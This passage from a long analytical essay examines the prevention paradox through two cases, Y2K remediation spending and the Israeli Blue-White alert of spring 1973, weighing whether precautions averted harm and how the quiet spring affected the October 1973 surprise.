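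If this is right, the late starters are a poor example of what happens when people do nothing, but they may show how cheaply people could have done enough. In 1996, though, nobody could rely on the price of repairs falling, and the tools became cheap partly because early customers had paid for them.

The last reply is that people fixed things as they broke. Many organisations kept extra staff on duty over the new year or switched to manual operation, which limited the damage. Quiggin recommends the same policy, so this is hardly an objection to him. But it would have been risky for everyone to follow that policy at once. A firm can wait for its payroll program to fail if it can find a programmer that afternoon, but if nobody had made repairs in advance, other firms would have needed the same programmers at the same time. Fixing on failure also doesn't work when a program gives no sign that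 it has failed, as happened at the British hospital.

The unprepared countries may have had more than a few failures. The committee's list includes a broken boiler pump in Russia's far east that left 8,900 people without heating, and malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. But the list can't be used to rank countries. Japan, which Brown and Campbell counted among the well-prepared, has one of the longest entries, probably because its companies and ministries reported so much. Another 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some. We can be fairly confident that no unprepared country suffered a disaster, because a disaster would have been hard to hide, but we know much less about small failures.

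### Which forecasts were wrong?

Like Ferguson's critics, writers on Y2K often confuse a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts with a forecast of what will happen whatever people do. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine *Computerworld*. According to Slate, hardly anyone in the industry was working on the problem then, and de Jager warned of what would happen if that continued. More people did start working on it, so what happened on 1 January 2000 could not show whether he was right.

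Later forecasters had to allow for the repairs, and their predictions can be checked against what happened. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought significant economic harm was likely in the short term but was very unsure how much. In June of that year Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. This uncertainty was reasonable at the time, and the disruption turned out to be minor.

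Forecasts about unprepared countries were inaccurate. In November 1999 a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised people not to travel to Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some places. These warnings already assumed that the countries had done little to prepare, so the argument that repairs averted disaster doesn't excuse them. The forecasters had either overestimated the countries' vulnerability or underestimated the repairs under way. The Senate committee called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and thought that the forecasters had, at least in part, underestimated the repairs.

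The forecasts about embedded chips were less accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. For plants with 10,000 chips each, the earlier projection implied 200 to 300 failures per plant, and the later figure implied one failure for every ten plants. The word "failure" was also misleading, because it often meant that a machine would log the wrong date but keep working. The Cooperation Center regretted that people had too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

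Repairs can't explain this gap, because the lower figure came from tests of the chips themselves. Quiggin was right about embedded chips, and warnings that power stations and lifts would stop were close to a false alarm.

By the end of 1999 most official forecasters had become less pessimistic. Brown and Campbell expected no more than a temporary effect on American growth. Koskinen told Congress in November that the country's power, telephone and banking networks would make a successful transition, although "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). The Cooperation Center had predicted few serious disruptions, if any, since September. In 1998 some experts had expected a catastrophe, but most had changed their minds before New Year's Eve 1999 and were not surprised when none came.

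### Was the last part of the spending worth it?

A repair programme can be worth its total cost even if the last tenth of the money was wasted. Suppose a company has 100 minor programs, each of which costs $1,000 to check, and one contains a date fault that would cause $20,000 in repairs and disruption. Checking them all would cost $100,000 to save $20,000, so the company should wait and fix the fault when it appears. But if the faulty program pays pensions to a million people, a failure would cost far more than $100,000, and the company should check all 100. The odds of finding a fault are the same in both cases, but a failure would do much more harm in the second.

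The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Quiggin always made an exception for systems whose failure would be critical, and in his retrospective he accepted that the repairs had been a success for programmers in large organisations that depended on correct dates. His complaint is about Y2K work elsewhere. He sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and it was officially advised to check even its microwave ovens. Some of the programmers who replied to him conceded that there had been this kind of overkill.

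Many businesses also did what Quiggin wanted. Brown and Campbell found that firms had separated critical systems from non-critical ones and left much of the non-critical work until last, or until after the new year, when faults would be cheaper to find. In one survey, about 10% of businesses planned to repair equipment with embedded chips only if it failed. This makes me doubt Quiggin's stronger claim that most of the money was wasted. He never adds up the cost of repairing critical systems, and without that figure nobody can tell what share was spent on the rest.

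The Senate committee judged the spending justified because of what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999, when the threat looked severe. That is a fair way to judge decisions made then, but it doesn't justify spending in late 1999, after the fears about chips had largely collapsed and several months of the 2000 financial year had passed without serious trouble. Quiggin thought the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Americans were then spending about $30 billion a year, so if he was right, they could have saved at most about $15 billion by acting on it in the second half of the year. They would still have had to finish testing the systems they had already taken apart.

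Defenders add that the work brought other benefits. Many organisations made their first complete list of computer systems, scrapped old ones and wrote emergency plans. According to ephektikoi's summary, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein argued in 2000 that people had wildly exaggerated the problem, but that most organisations that spent heavily were right to do so because they badly needed to put their software in order. These gains were real, but they don't show how serious the danger was, and a company could have listed its computers without a scare.

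Governments might have settled some of this by comparing similar offices that had and hadn't repaired the same software, while people still remembered what they had done. Quiggin found no such study. The official Australian account of a programme said to have cost A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs and benefits.

### From success to punch line

Many people soon concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers by the publisher CMP Media, in which 63% said that Y2K had been mostly hype. He also looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003, and more than 100 treated it as an unfounded scare or as a boom in equipment sales that had ended in a slump.

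The survey can't show whether the quiet new year persuaded these people that the danger was hype, since some of them may have thought so all along. Brown and Campbell mention polls in which the public grew less worried during 1999, so opinion was already shifting before the new year. Measuring the effect of the quiet new year would have required asking the same people the same question in December 1999 and again a few months later.

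In late 2009, Slate described Y2K as a punch line on YouTube and a stock warning against listening to cranks. It also reported that people were citing the uneventful start of 2000 as an argument against doing much about global warming. Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher who had studied the politics of Y2K with John Phillimore, attributed this to the prevention paradox, though he did not use that term.

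Davison had other reasons to doubt that Y2K would help the climate cause. Y2K had a fixed deadline and affected an industry that already replaced its products every few years. People saw it as a design error, and fixing it did not require anyone to travel less or eat differently. Governments might therefore have found it easier to act on Y2K than on climate change, even if everyone had agreed afterwards that the repairs were a success.

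An article in The Conversation similarly complained that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted. Neither article measures whether the argument changed anyone's mind. People who already reject climate science may cite Y2K simply because it is a convenient example.

Y2K is a bad example for dismissing warnings about climate change, whether the danger was averted or exaggerated. If the repairs averted serious harm, the experts who called for them were right. If the danger was exaggerated, the people who warn about the climate might be making the same mistake, but Quiggin, the leading Y2K sceptic, thinks they aren't. In *An echo of Y2K*, a blog post he wrote as John Q (2009), he called the computer problem "largely spurious" and climate change "all too real". He wrote that officials had based the big decisions about Y2K on anecdotes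 and the reports of consultants who stood to profit, without a serious scientific study of the problem. Climate scientists had published their evidence for decades, and governments had still done far less about it.

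## Was Egypt about to attack Israel in May 1973?

Egypt was preparing for war in the spring of 1973, but the evidence doesn't show that it had decided to attack in May, and there is little sign that Israel's precautions deterred it. Historians have to work out what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, intended. He reportedly told a friend that he would attack by the middle of May, but later wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to.

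### Why Israel depended on a warning

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and afterwards the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph (2009) explains in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* that reservists made up about 80% of Israel's ground forces and that the army needed at least 48 hours to mobilise them. The army planned to defend Sinai with 300 tanks from a regular division and about 600 more from two reserve divisions. Israel therefore needed at least two days' warning of an attack, but it could not call reservists away from their jobs every time Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, gave a threatening speech.

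Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range aircraft that could strike inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief the Conception. In Bar-Joseph's account, military intelligence also expected Egypt to wait for missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egypt's interior. This made sense if Egypt meant to reconquer all of Sinai, because its army would have to cross open desert under attack from a much stronger air force.

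In October 1972, however, Sadat settled for much less and ordered a plan to seize a strip of Sinai about 10 kilometres deep, which Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could cover from the other side of the canal. He expected even a small war to make the superpowers press Israel to negotiate. *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (Bar-Joseph, 2023), written for Israeli military intelligence in 1998, describes a meeting on 24 October 1972 at which Sadat told his commanders that Egypt would fight with the weapons it already had. Some doubted that it could. Two days later he replaced the war minister. An army that stayed within range of its own missiles had much less need of long-range bombers, so the Conception was already out of date.

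### From the first reports to the end of Blue-White

Israel had a smaller scare before the one in spring. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* recounts that in November the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, heard that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. On 1 December the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the chance of an attempt to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted this estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Within weeks, Israel heard that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

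According to Bar-Joseph, more reports in January 1973 described the October meeting, an order to plan a canal crossing, and successful practice at breaking through earth ramparts like those on the Israeli side. In one version, Egypt intended to begin a long campaign of commando raids and air strikes in May, coordinated with Syria, instead of a full offensive. Other reports said that some Egyptian officers did not believe Sadat would renew the fighting at all.

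In an April interview, Sadat warned that he would go back to war. My Jewish Learning notes that he had made the same threat in 1971 and 1972, and that most observers remained sceptical. But more specific warnings began to reach Israel on 11 April. Its best source was Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and the son-in-law of the previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. In the months before October, Marwan gave the Mossad the Egyptian army's master plan for crossing the canal, although The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* says it had no date. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter on Egyptian and Soviet planning, says reports from Marwan and others of an imminent attack led Israel to call a costly alert in April.

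On 20 April, CIA director James Schlesinger (1973), in *Egyptian Military Intentions*, also listed visible signs of a possible attack for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Egypt had moved anti-aircraft missiles to within 20 miles of the canal and bombers from Aswan to the Cairo area, and Libya had sent it Mirage fighters. Schlesinger found no pattern that pointed to a particular operation at a particular time, and he did not think fighting was imminent. He also reported, citing Israel's ambassador in Washington, that some top Israelis disagreed and thought Sadat intended to strike.

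On 24 April, Zeira told Meir and other ministers of warnings that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. He did not believe the warnings. Zaki Shalom's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* quotes the minutes of the meeting, in which Zeira called the likelihood that Egypt would open fire in May "very small". He argued that Egypt knew its army was inferior and that the Soviet Union kept telling the Arabs a war would be a disaster.

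Elazar was less confident. In January 1974 he told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the later war, that he had agreed the probability of war was low but had thought it the highest since 1967. Ynet's *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public* also quotes his complaint that when intelligence officers said "slim chances" they meant that something would not happen. The two men's estimates were closer than they sound, because if the chance of war had risen from 1% to 5%, Zeira could call it very small and Elazar could call it the highest in six years. Zeira was also talking about May, while Elazar wanted the army ready for a possible war in the summer.

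The result was Blue-White, a programme to raise the army's readiness. The general staff held long discussions and revised its war plans down to division level, and the government told the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer. On 9 May Elazar presented his plans to Meir. According to the Hebrew site Dyoma, he told her that the air force would break the enemy and the ground forces would then advance in pursuit. In the standard account, Israel also called up some reservists in case Egypt attacked, but that claim is one of the points now in dispute.

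Elazar testified that Blue-White cost 60 million over the existing budget. Ynet gives the sum in shekels, but Israel did not adopt the shekel until 1980, so he must have meant Israeli pounds. At the official rate of 4.20 pounds to the dollar, this was about $14 million. The full cost would be higher, because his figure excludes work the army had already budgeted for and any output employers lost while their staff were on military duty.

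May and June passed without an attack. In a speech on 17 July, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, took comfort from the recent summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The army ended Blue-White in August, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

### Did the alert deter Egypt?

The traditional view is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring and that Israel deterred them. Some evidence supports this. Egypt had made real preparations, Israel took precautions, and Egypt attacked only in October, when Israel had not mobilised in time. Bar-Joseph also uses the memoirs of Mohamed Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy, the Egyptian army's head of operations, to show that planners in late 1972 counted on surprise to make up for their weakness. If Egypt saw Israel mobilising, it might well have decided to wait.

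But this view holds only if Sadat was ready to order an attack, learned of Israel's measures, and changed his mind because of them. The best evidence would be an Egyptian document from those weeks, such as a note of a meeting at which a general reported Israeli call-ups and Sadat then postponed the operation. Quandt (2023) explains that the American archives have been open for years and that Israel has recently opened its own, whereas the Egyptian side has produced memoirs and other first-hand accounts. Memoirs can show that Egypt prepared for war, but they are weak evidence of why Sadat did not order an attack.

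The scare of December 1972 is another reason to doubt that the Blue-White alert prevented an attack. Sadat had reportedly ordered his army to open fire and then backed out, months before the alert began. Israel was making some preparations then too, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Sadat had recently dropped one plan and might have dropped another without any alert.

Even if Israel deterred Egypt, the Blue-White alert may not have been the reason. Elazar told ministers that fear of a military failure had kept Egypt from opening fire at the end of 1971. If the same fear restrained Sadat in 1973, Israel deterred him with aircraft and tanks it had owned for years, and the extra 60 million pounds might have added nothing. To credit Blue-White, someone would have to show that Egypt was willing to attack the Israeli army as it stood in April but not the slightly readier one of May.

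By October, at least, Israel's strength did not keep Egypt from attacking. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that Sadat respected Israeli power so much that he planned a war with aims small enough for a weaker army to achieve. If so, Israel could have deterred an invasion of the whole of Sinai without deterring the smaller attack that Sadat planned.

### Other reasons to wait

In *Golda Meir*, the Israeli political scientist Hanan Shai says that Egypt and Syria intended to go to war in the spring but were stopped by Soviet pressure, not by fear of the Israeli army. He gives no source for this. Greene's *Telegram From the Interests Section in Egypt to the Department of State*, sent in May 1973, supports part of his account. In April a source had told American diplomats in Cairo that Sadat had spoken to Mohammed Dakroury, an old political friend, of an offensive across the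 canal between 15 April and 15 May. After 15 May, the source asked Dakroury what had happened. Dakroury replied that Sadat had meant to attack, but the Soviets had talked him out of it by telling him that he would have to wait at least two years before he could attack and win.

The telegram is valuable because it dates from that May, before anybody knew about the October war. Dakroury also said that Sadat would not accept a two-year delay and would attack much sooner, and he was right. But the story passed from Sadat to Dakroury to an unnamed source before it reached the diplomats. Dakroury may also have had a motive for telling it, because his friend Sadat had just missed a deadline and it sounded better to say that the Russians had stopped him than that he had never been serious.

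Other records confirm that the Soviets advised against war. Zeira told the cabinet so in April, and the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), an estimate dated 17 May, found that they were warning Sadat and making sure that Washington knew about it. In February, however, Meir had told a parliamentary committee that the Soviets were neither encouraging Egypt to fight nor telling it not to. It is also unclear whether Sadat heeded their advice. At an Israeli general staff meeting on 16 April, a speaker who was probably Zeira said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so "even if the Russians tell them 'no'". Sadat had expelled his Soviet military advisers the previous summer, and in October he went to war even though Brezhnev had said at the June summit that he opposed renewed fighting.

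Shai may also be wrong to contrast Soviet pressure with fear of Israel. In Dakroury's version, the Soviets persuaded Sadat by telling him that he would lose to the Israeli army. Blue-White still deserves no credit in this version, because the Soviets were talking about a gap in military strength that Egypt would need at least two years to close, and a spring alert could not have created such a gap.

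The superpower summit might have persuaded Sadat to wait even without pressure from Moscow. If he wanted the Americans to press Israel, it made sense to find out what Nixon and Brezhnev would offer in June before he started a war. The CIA expected him to keep up his threats through a United Nations debate in early June and the summit later that month, and thought the danger would rise if neither gave him anything useful. Kissinger later claimed that he had delayed an attack until after the summit by getting the Soviets to restrain Sadat. *We Will be Two Ismails* rejects this claim, arguing that Egypt and Syria had already settled on an attack in October. If that is correct, there was no spring attack for Kissinger or Blue-White to prevent. But an existing October plan is hard to reconcile with what Dakroury said, unless Sadat had misled his friend or the plan had changed after their conversation.

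Sadat may not have been ready. According to Schlesinger, a Soviet team had inspected Egypt's Soviet-made equipment in February and found it in poor condition. The CIA estimated in May that Egypt could launch a very limited action but would need further preparations for anything sizable. Egypt also had to coordinate with Syria, and during the first half of the year its war minister was still travelling between Moscow and Damascus to arrange plans and weapons. The calendar may also have mattered, because an army bridging a canal at night needs suitable moonlight and currents. If it misses one set of dates, it may have to wait weeks or months for another.

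These explanations could all be true. Sadat had unreliable equipment, an ally who was still making plans and a summit five weeks away. He had several reasons to wait, and might have found it convenient to blame the Russians. If any combination of them decided the matter, the threat was called off for other reasons, just as the danger from the homeowner's wiring ended once her heaters were gone.

### Was Sadat bluffing?

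Sadat wrote in his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978) that he had no intention of starting a war in May. He says he staged a press campaign and civil defence measures to make Israel think that war was near, as part of a plan to deceive it.

American officials had suspected something like this at the time. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, judged that the Arab states' military moves could be preparation for an attack but were also meant to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions* (Saunders, 1973), a memorandum to Kissinger of 15 May, reported that analysts did not regard Egypt's mock air raids, civil defence exercises and "war" meetings as practical steps towards war. The National Security Council's *President's Wednesday Briefing* (1973), prepared for Nixon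 on 16 May, called the evidence on whether Sadat had decided to fight inconclusive, and added that Israel's official estimate was a low probability of war.

These documents are less independent of one another than they look. Bar-Joseph notes that the CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war, so when it also doubted that Sadat would attack, it may partly have been repeating Zeira's opinion. The lack of clear preparations on the ground is also weak evidence that Egypt was not about to attack. Schlesinger had warned that the Americans would probably not see ground forces preparing, because many units were already in position between Cairo and the canal. The analysts also underestimated Egypt's army. They judged in the estimate of 17 May that Egypt could not seize and hold any part of Sinai against Israeli opposition, but five months later Egypt set out to do roughly that.

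The idea that Egypt was only bluffing also leaves much unexplained. Sadat did not need to sack a war minister to frighten Israel, and the secret meeting of October 1972 would have been a strange way to do so. The memoirs of Gamasy and of Saad el-Shazly, then the Egyptian chief of staff, describe months of practical work after that meeting. In November and December 1972, for example, Egypt built 30 earthworks along the canal from which tanks and anti-tank missiles could fire across it. Bar-Joseph concludes that much of the information points to real Egyptian preparations for war as early as the spring of 1973.

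Egypt's army could have been practising for war while Sadat used the practice as a threat. Schlesinger reported that Sadat had told a foreign intelligence chief that fighting must begin within the next few months, because only fighting would make other countries intervene and get Egypt better terms. Sadat may have meant it, or he may have hoped that the remark would reach Washington. Either way, he risked little by making the threat as long as he could still decide not to carry it out. The CIA thought that he wanted "a controlled crisis", and Elazar told the commission that Sadat's policy was to decide not to decide.

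If this is right, Sadat had not yet decided in May whether to attack. He was willing to fight that year if diplomacy failed, but he had not concluded that it had. Roger Merrick, a junior analyst at the State Department, came close to this view at the time. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* describes a memorandum from May in which he put the chance of war within six months at better than even unless the Americans offered a credible peace initiative. His forecast was compatible with that of the CIA, which judged only that substantial fighting was unlikely in the next few weeks.

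### What the Israeli minutes add

Yoav Gelber (2013), in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, challenges the traditional account from the Israeli side. He used the minutes of cabinet meetings, general staff meetings and other consultations, and concluded that Israel's leaders had not seen war as an imminent threat and that their measures were for the medium and long term, so they could not have affected an attack in May. He also argues that Israel had called up the reservists because the army needed people to march in the military parade in Jerusalem on 7 May, the country's twenty-fifth Independence Day.

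Gelber explains the excitement that spring differently. Under the Conception, Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike inside Israel, and in April Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunter jets arrived in Egypt. In his view this met the condition, so intelligence officers could no longer dismiss the possibility of war. The government followed procedure by sharing its assessment with the White House and the CIA, updating its plans and telling the army to be ready by the end of the summer.

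Much of the other evidence fits this account. The minutes contain Zeira's estimate for May, and the official Israeli estimate that reached Nixon was equally calm. Elazar testified that he had been preparing for the summer. He also told the commission that in 1972 he had chosen to put resources into strengthening the army instead of keeping it on high daily alert, and Blue-White seems to continue that policy. Strengthening the army by August made sense for a general who expected war in the summer, but it would have been a poor response to a report that Egypt would attack the next week.

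Gelber may put the end of the Conception too early. Bar-Joseph argues that Egypt never met its conditions before the war, and that Zeira and his senior analysts believed in it until the last moment. The two historians differ partly in what they count as its end. By the CIA's account, the Mirages threatened Israel more than Egypt's Soviet-supplied planes did, but only slightly improved Egypt's ability to attack from the air. An analyst could reasonably have seen their arrival either as the sign everyone was waiting for or as too small a change to matter. Zeira evidently leaned toward the second view, since he told ministers about the warnings, and the aircraft did not change his mind about May.

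Israel's ambassador said that top Israelis thought Sadat meant to strike, although the minutes suggest a calmer mood. They may have said so outside formal meetings, or the ambassador may have exaggerated to get Washington's attention. Quandt points out that Kissinger often communicated with Meir through her ambassador without leaving a record in the American files, so the official papers on either side can omit some of what leaders told each other.

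Even if Gelber is right about all of this, he has shown only what Israel believed, and the traditional account also makes a claim about Egypt. Egyptian intelligence might have noticed thousands of Israeli reservists in uniform in early May and mistaken the parade for a mobilisation. Sadat might then have called off an attack, even though Israel had never intended the parade as a precaution. There is no evidence that this happened, but Israeli minutes could not rule it out. For Egypt's intentions, Gelber uses the same Egyptian memoirs as everyone else, and argues that their descriptions of the preparations and the choice of a date for the attack refute the traditional account.

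His argument about the reservists should be easier to check. Call-up orders are dated and name units, and the army must have known which units went to Jerusalem. If most of the reservists went home after the parade, the alert was much smaller than people remember. If some went to Sinai or stayed in uniform for weeks afterwards, he has explained only part of the call-up.

### Witnesses with something to protect

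Almost everyone who later described that spring had a motive to remember it a certain way. Sadat had the most to gain from calling it a bluff. After the October 1973 war, he could present an attack that never came as a clever trick, whereas a postponement on Soviet advice would have embarrassed him because he had expelled the Soviet advisers. His story may still be true, and the civil defence exercises he describes did take place, but his memoir is unreliable even on simpler matters. Bar-Joseph notes that it gives the wrong date for the October 1972 meeting where he told his commanders to prepare for war.

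Elazar was speaking to an inquiry that would recommend his dismissal for failing to prepare the army, so it helped him to recall that he had taken the danger more seriously than Zeira had. The minutes of December 1972 partly support him, because they show him calling for preparations before he needed to defend his reputation. But they also show him accepting Zeira's estimate, which suggests that he may have remembered the disagreement as larger than it was. Zeira could point out that his estimate for May had come true. If Blue-White had deterred an attack, however, the estimate would have been wrong about Egypt's intentions and would have come true only because of a precaution that Elazar had wanted.

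Bar-Joseph met the same problem when he interviewed former intelligence officers in the 1990s. One of them described the effect of time on the evidence as "losing and processing" it. Bar-Joseph found that the officers' share of responsibility for the failure in October still influenced what they said a quarter of a century later. His documents were also biased. They came largely from a collection by Yoel Ben-Porat, a retired brigadier general, who had gathered almost nothing but warnings, so anyone who read them would think war looked likely. Bar-Joseph recognised this and looked for reassuring reports that Ben-Porat might have left out. He found hardly any sign that they had existed, although he did not have time to go through all the raw intelligence himself.

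For these reasons, the papers from before October deserve more weight than the memoirs. They support the view that Egypt was making real preparations, that the Soviets advised against war, and that Sadat was using the threat of war to get a settlement. They don't show that he had ordered an attack for May, or that anything Israel did that spring changed his mind. An Egyptian order for a May attack could still confirm the first part of the traditional account, but confirming that Israel deterred Sadat would take a second document recording why he cancelled the order.

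## Did the quiet of May 1973 help cause the surprise of October?

The quiet of May 1973 probably helped cause the surprise of October, but only a little. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said that Egypt would not attack in May, and his colleagues seem to have been slower to overrule him in October, when he was wrong, because he had been right in the spring. But the beliefs that misled Israel that autumn predated the spring alert, and most would have done the same harm without it.

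People who blame the quiet spring for the October surprise argue that it had a cry-wolf effect. In their account, war did not come, so Zeira looked wise and the money spent on Blue-White looked wasted. When Egypt massed troops in the autumn, Israel's leaders thought they were seeing the same thing again and waited too long to call up the reservists. Some parts of this account have much better evidence than others.

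### What Zeira gained by being right

*How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (QOSHE, 2025), a Times of Israel article published after Zeira's death, says that his standing rose. According to the article, insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool, and neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses afterwards. This is a journalist's summary from half a century later, but it is plausible because Zeira had held his post for only about six months when he disagreed with two much more famous soldiers, and events seemed to prove him right.

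One such success should have added little to anyone's confidence in Zeira. Suppose the chance of an Egyptian attack in any one month was 5%. An intelligence chief who always said "no war", without reading a single report, would be right 95% of the time, while a skilled one might be right 99% of the time. A minister who thought Zeira equally likely to be either kind of chief should have raised the probability that he was skilled from 50% to only 51% after one quiet month. The minister could have learned much more from a month in which Egypt attacked, but too late to prepare for that attack.

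Zeira's reasons deserved more attention than the fact that his forecast came true. He had said that the Arabs would not fight because they knew they were not ready. According to QOSHE, Sadat had meant to attack in May but agreed to wait because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. The article concludes that Zeira was right for the wrong reasons. That is slightly harsh, since by this account Syria was not ready. But if the account is correct, the obstacle was going to disappear within months, and a forecast based on it needed revising by autumn. Anyone who trusted Zeira more simply because May was quiet showed outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known when it was made.

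In October, Dayan and Elazar only partly deferred to Zeira. Dayan was uneasy about the September warnings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing Apocalypse*, and ten days before Yom Kippur he flew to the Golan Heights with Elazar and Zeira. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira rated the likelihood of war as extremely low. Shmuel Even describes this in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* as a clear policy of managing risk. Elazar had responded to Zeira in much the same way in December 1972, so the quiet spring can't fully explain Elazar's behaviour in October.

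Zeira's office also gave him power that did not depend on his record. The Agranat Commission (1974) found that his branch was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no rival estimate. The commission described him as an officer of outstanding intellectual ability whom his superiors regarded highly, and who tended to act as the final arbiter. A new chief who had made no forecast in May would have had the same monopoly.

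### Did anyone remember the cost?

A remark attributed to Dayan would be the best evidence that the cost of the spring alert mattered in October, if he really made it. Asked why he had not mobilised, he supposedly answered that Sadat had already made him do it twice, at great cost, and that he had not taken the third occasion seriously. The story seems to come from Sadat's memoir, in which Sadat also claims to have staged the spring crisis as a deception. He wanted readers to believe that the deception had worked, and such an admission from the Israeli defence minister would support his claim. The remark should therefore count for very little without a record of Dayan saying it himself.

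It also fits the other evidence badly. If Gelber is right that the reservists in May came for the Independence Day parade, Israel did not mobilise against Egypt even once that spring. And if Dayan had dismissed the danger because of two false alarms, it is odd that the warnings in September worried him.

Dayan's statements at the time give a different picture. On 17 July, two months after the feared attack had failed to come, he told senior security officials that a planned, total Arab war was "not on the horizon in the near future". He added that if one did break out, he would make another speech and explain why. Shalom identifies the main grounds for this confidence as relations between the superpowers, the political situation in the Arab states, the condition of Arab society, and Israel's military strength. Dayan thought Sadat was a very weak leader and the Egyptian public was too tired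 to change anything. Shalom's list does not include the spring warnings of an attack that did not come. With an election due in October, Dayan may have preferred not to dwell on an expensive alert, but his other reasons were enough to make him confident.

The evidence that false alarms mattered is better for Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, who met the Egyptian informant Ashraf Marwan in London on the night of 5 October. According to an account from Bar-Joseph's book *The Angel* (2016), printed in The Daily Beast, Marwan told him that Sadat would go to war the next day. Zamir worried that this warning would prove false like earlier ones, and asked what it was based on. Marwan had given false alarms before, including some of the spring warnings. He could not promise that this one was different, because Sadat had changed his mind so often. A document published by the Israel State Archives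 records Marwan's estimate as a 99% chance of an attack on 6 October, with the last 1% allowing for Sadat to change his mind with his "finger on the button".

But Zamir was thinking of 1959, not the spring of 1973. In 1959 the army had called up reservists in an unannounced exercise, which frightened the country and led Egypt and Syria to call up theirs. Israelis named the affair the Night of the Ducks, and it ended the careers of two generals. Zamir imagined that emptying the synagogues on Yom Kippur for a war that never came would be far worse. A colleague who saw his draft message also reminded him of 1959.

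Zamir sent the warning anyway. His memory of false alarms led him to question Marwan harder, which was sensible, but not to ignore him. An hour's delay because of his doubts would have made little difference, since the army needed 48 hours to mobilise and the attack was less than half a day away. Bar-Joseph's account also reconstructs what Zamir was thinking 43 years earlier. Still, it is the most direct evidence that earlier alarms were on anyone's mind that night, and it makes 1959 at least as important as May 1973.

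### The autumn build-up did not resemble the spring one

The cry-wolf explanation holds only if the spring and autumn build-ups looked alike. In ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, a former Mossad director who attended Zeira's weekly briefings from June 1973 says they did not. He divides the warnings into three waves. In the winter of 1972–73, Egypt's plans were incomplete and nobody reported preparations at the front. From late April to early June, the main plan was ready but there were few reports of preparations at the front. In September and October, such reports arrived on an unprecedented scale. From mid-July, the Mossad's best sources also supplied 23 unequivocal warnings.

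He admits he was defending the Mossad's reputation, but the Agranat Commission agreed with him on this point. It found that the size and direction of the forces along the front lines were unprecedented.

Agents gave similar warnings in the spring and autumn, so an officer who read only their reports in September might have thought that the same people were predicting the same war again. But anyone who looked across the canal would have seen something new, and the quiet of May could have misled him only if he also had a harmless explanation for the troops there.

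Egypt gave its troop movements an innocent explanation by announcing a military exercise for 1–7 October. HistoryNet points out that the movements looked much like Egypt's exercises in previous autumns. Egyptian and Syrian leaders also told the press about deep rifts between their countries to make a joint attack seem unlikely. The former Mossad director says that even when scouts reported that water hoses had broken through the canal embankment, an officer in military intelligence told him in a call that they still thought it was an exercise. He remembers the call as being at midday, about two hours before the attack, so his memory of the time can't be exact.

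These exercises could have produced a cry-wolf effect even without the events of that spring. Israeli analysts had watched Egyptian troops gather on the canal before and then go home. Sadat had also spoken repeatedly of a "year of decision" that never seemed to come. By October, May was one of many apparent false alarms, and it is hard to see why it should get most of the blame.

### The other wrong lesson

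According to Shai, some Israeli officers believed that Egypt had been serious about attacking in the spring and that Israel's strength had deterred it. This belief also made them confident. They had not mistaken an averted threat for a false alarm, but if Soviet pressure stopped the attack, as Shai holds, they wrongly credited their own army.

An officer's best next step depended on what he thought had deterred Egypt. If he credited Blue-White, he had an excellent reason to demand another alert in October. If he credited Israel's general superiority, which had not changed, he could assume that Egypt would hold back again without any new precautions. Crediting the wrong safeguard can therefore mislead people as badly as dismissing a precaution.

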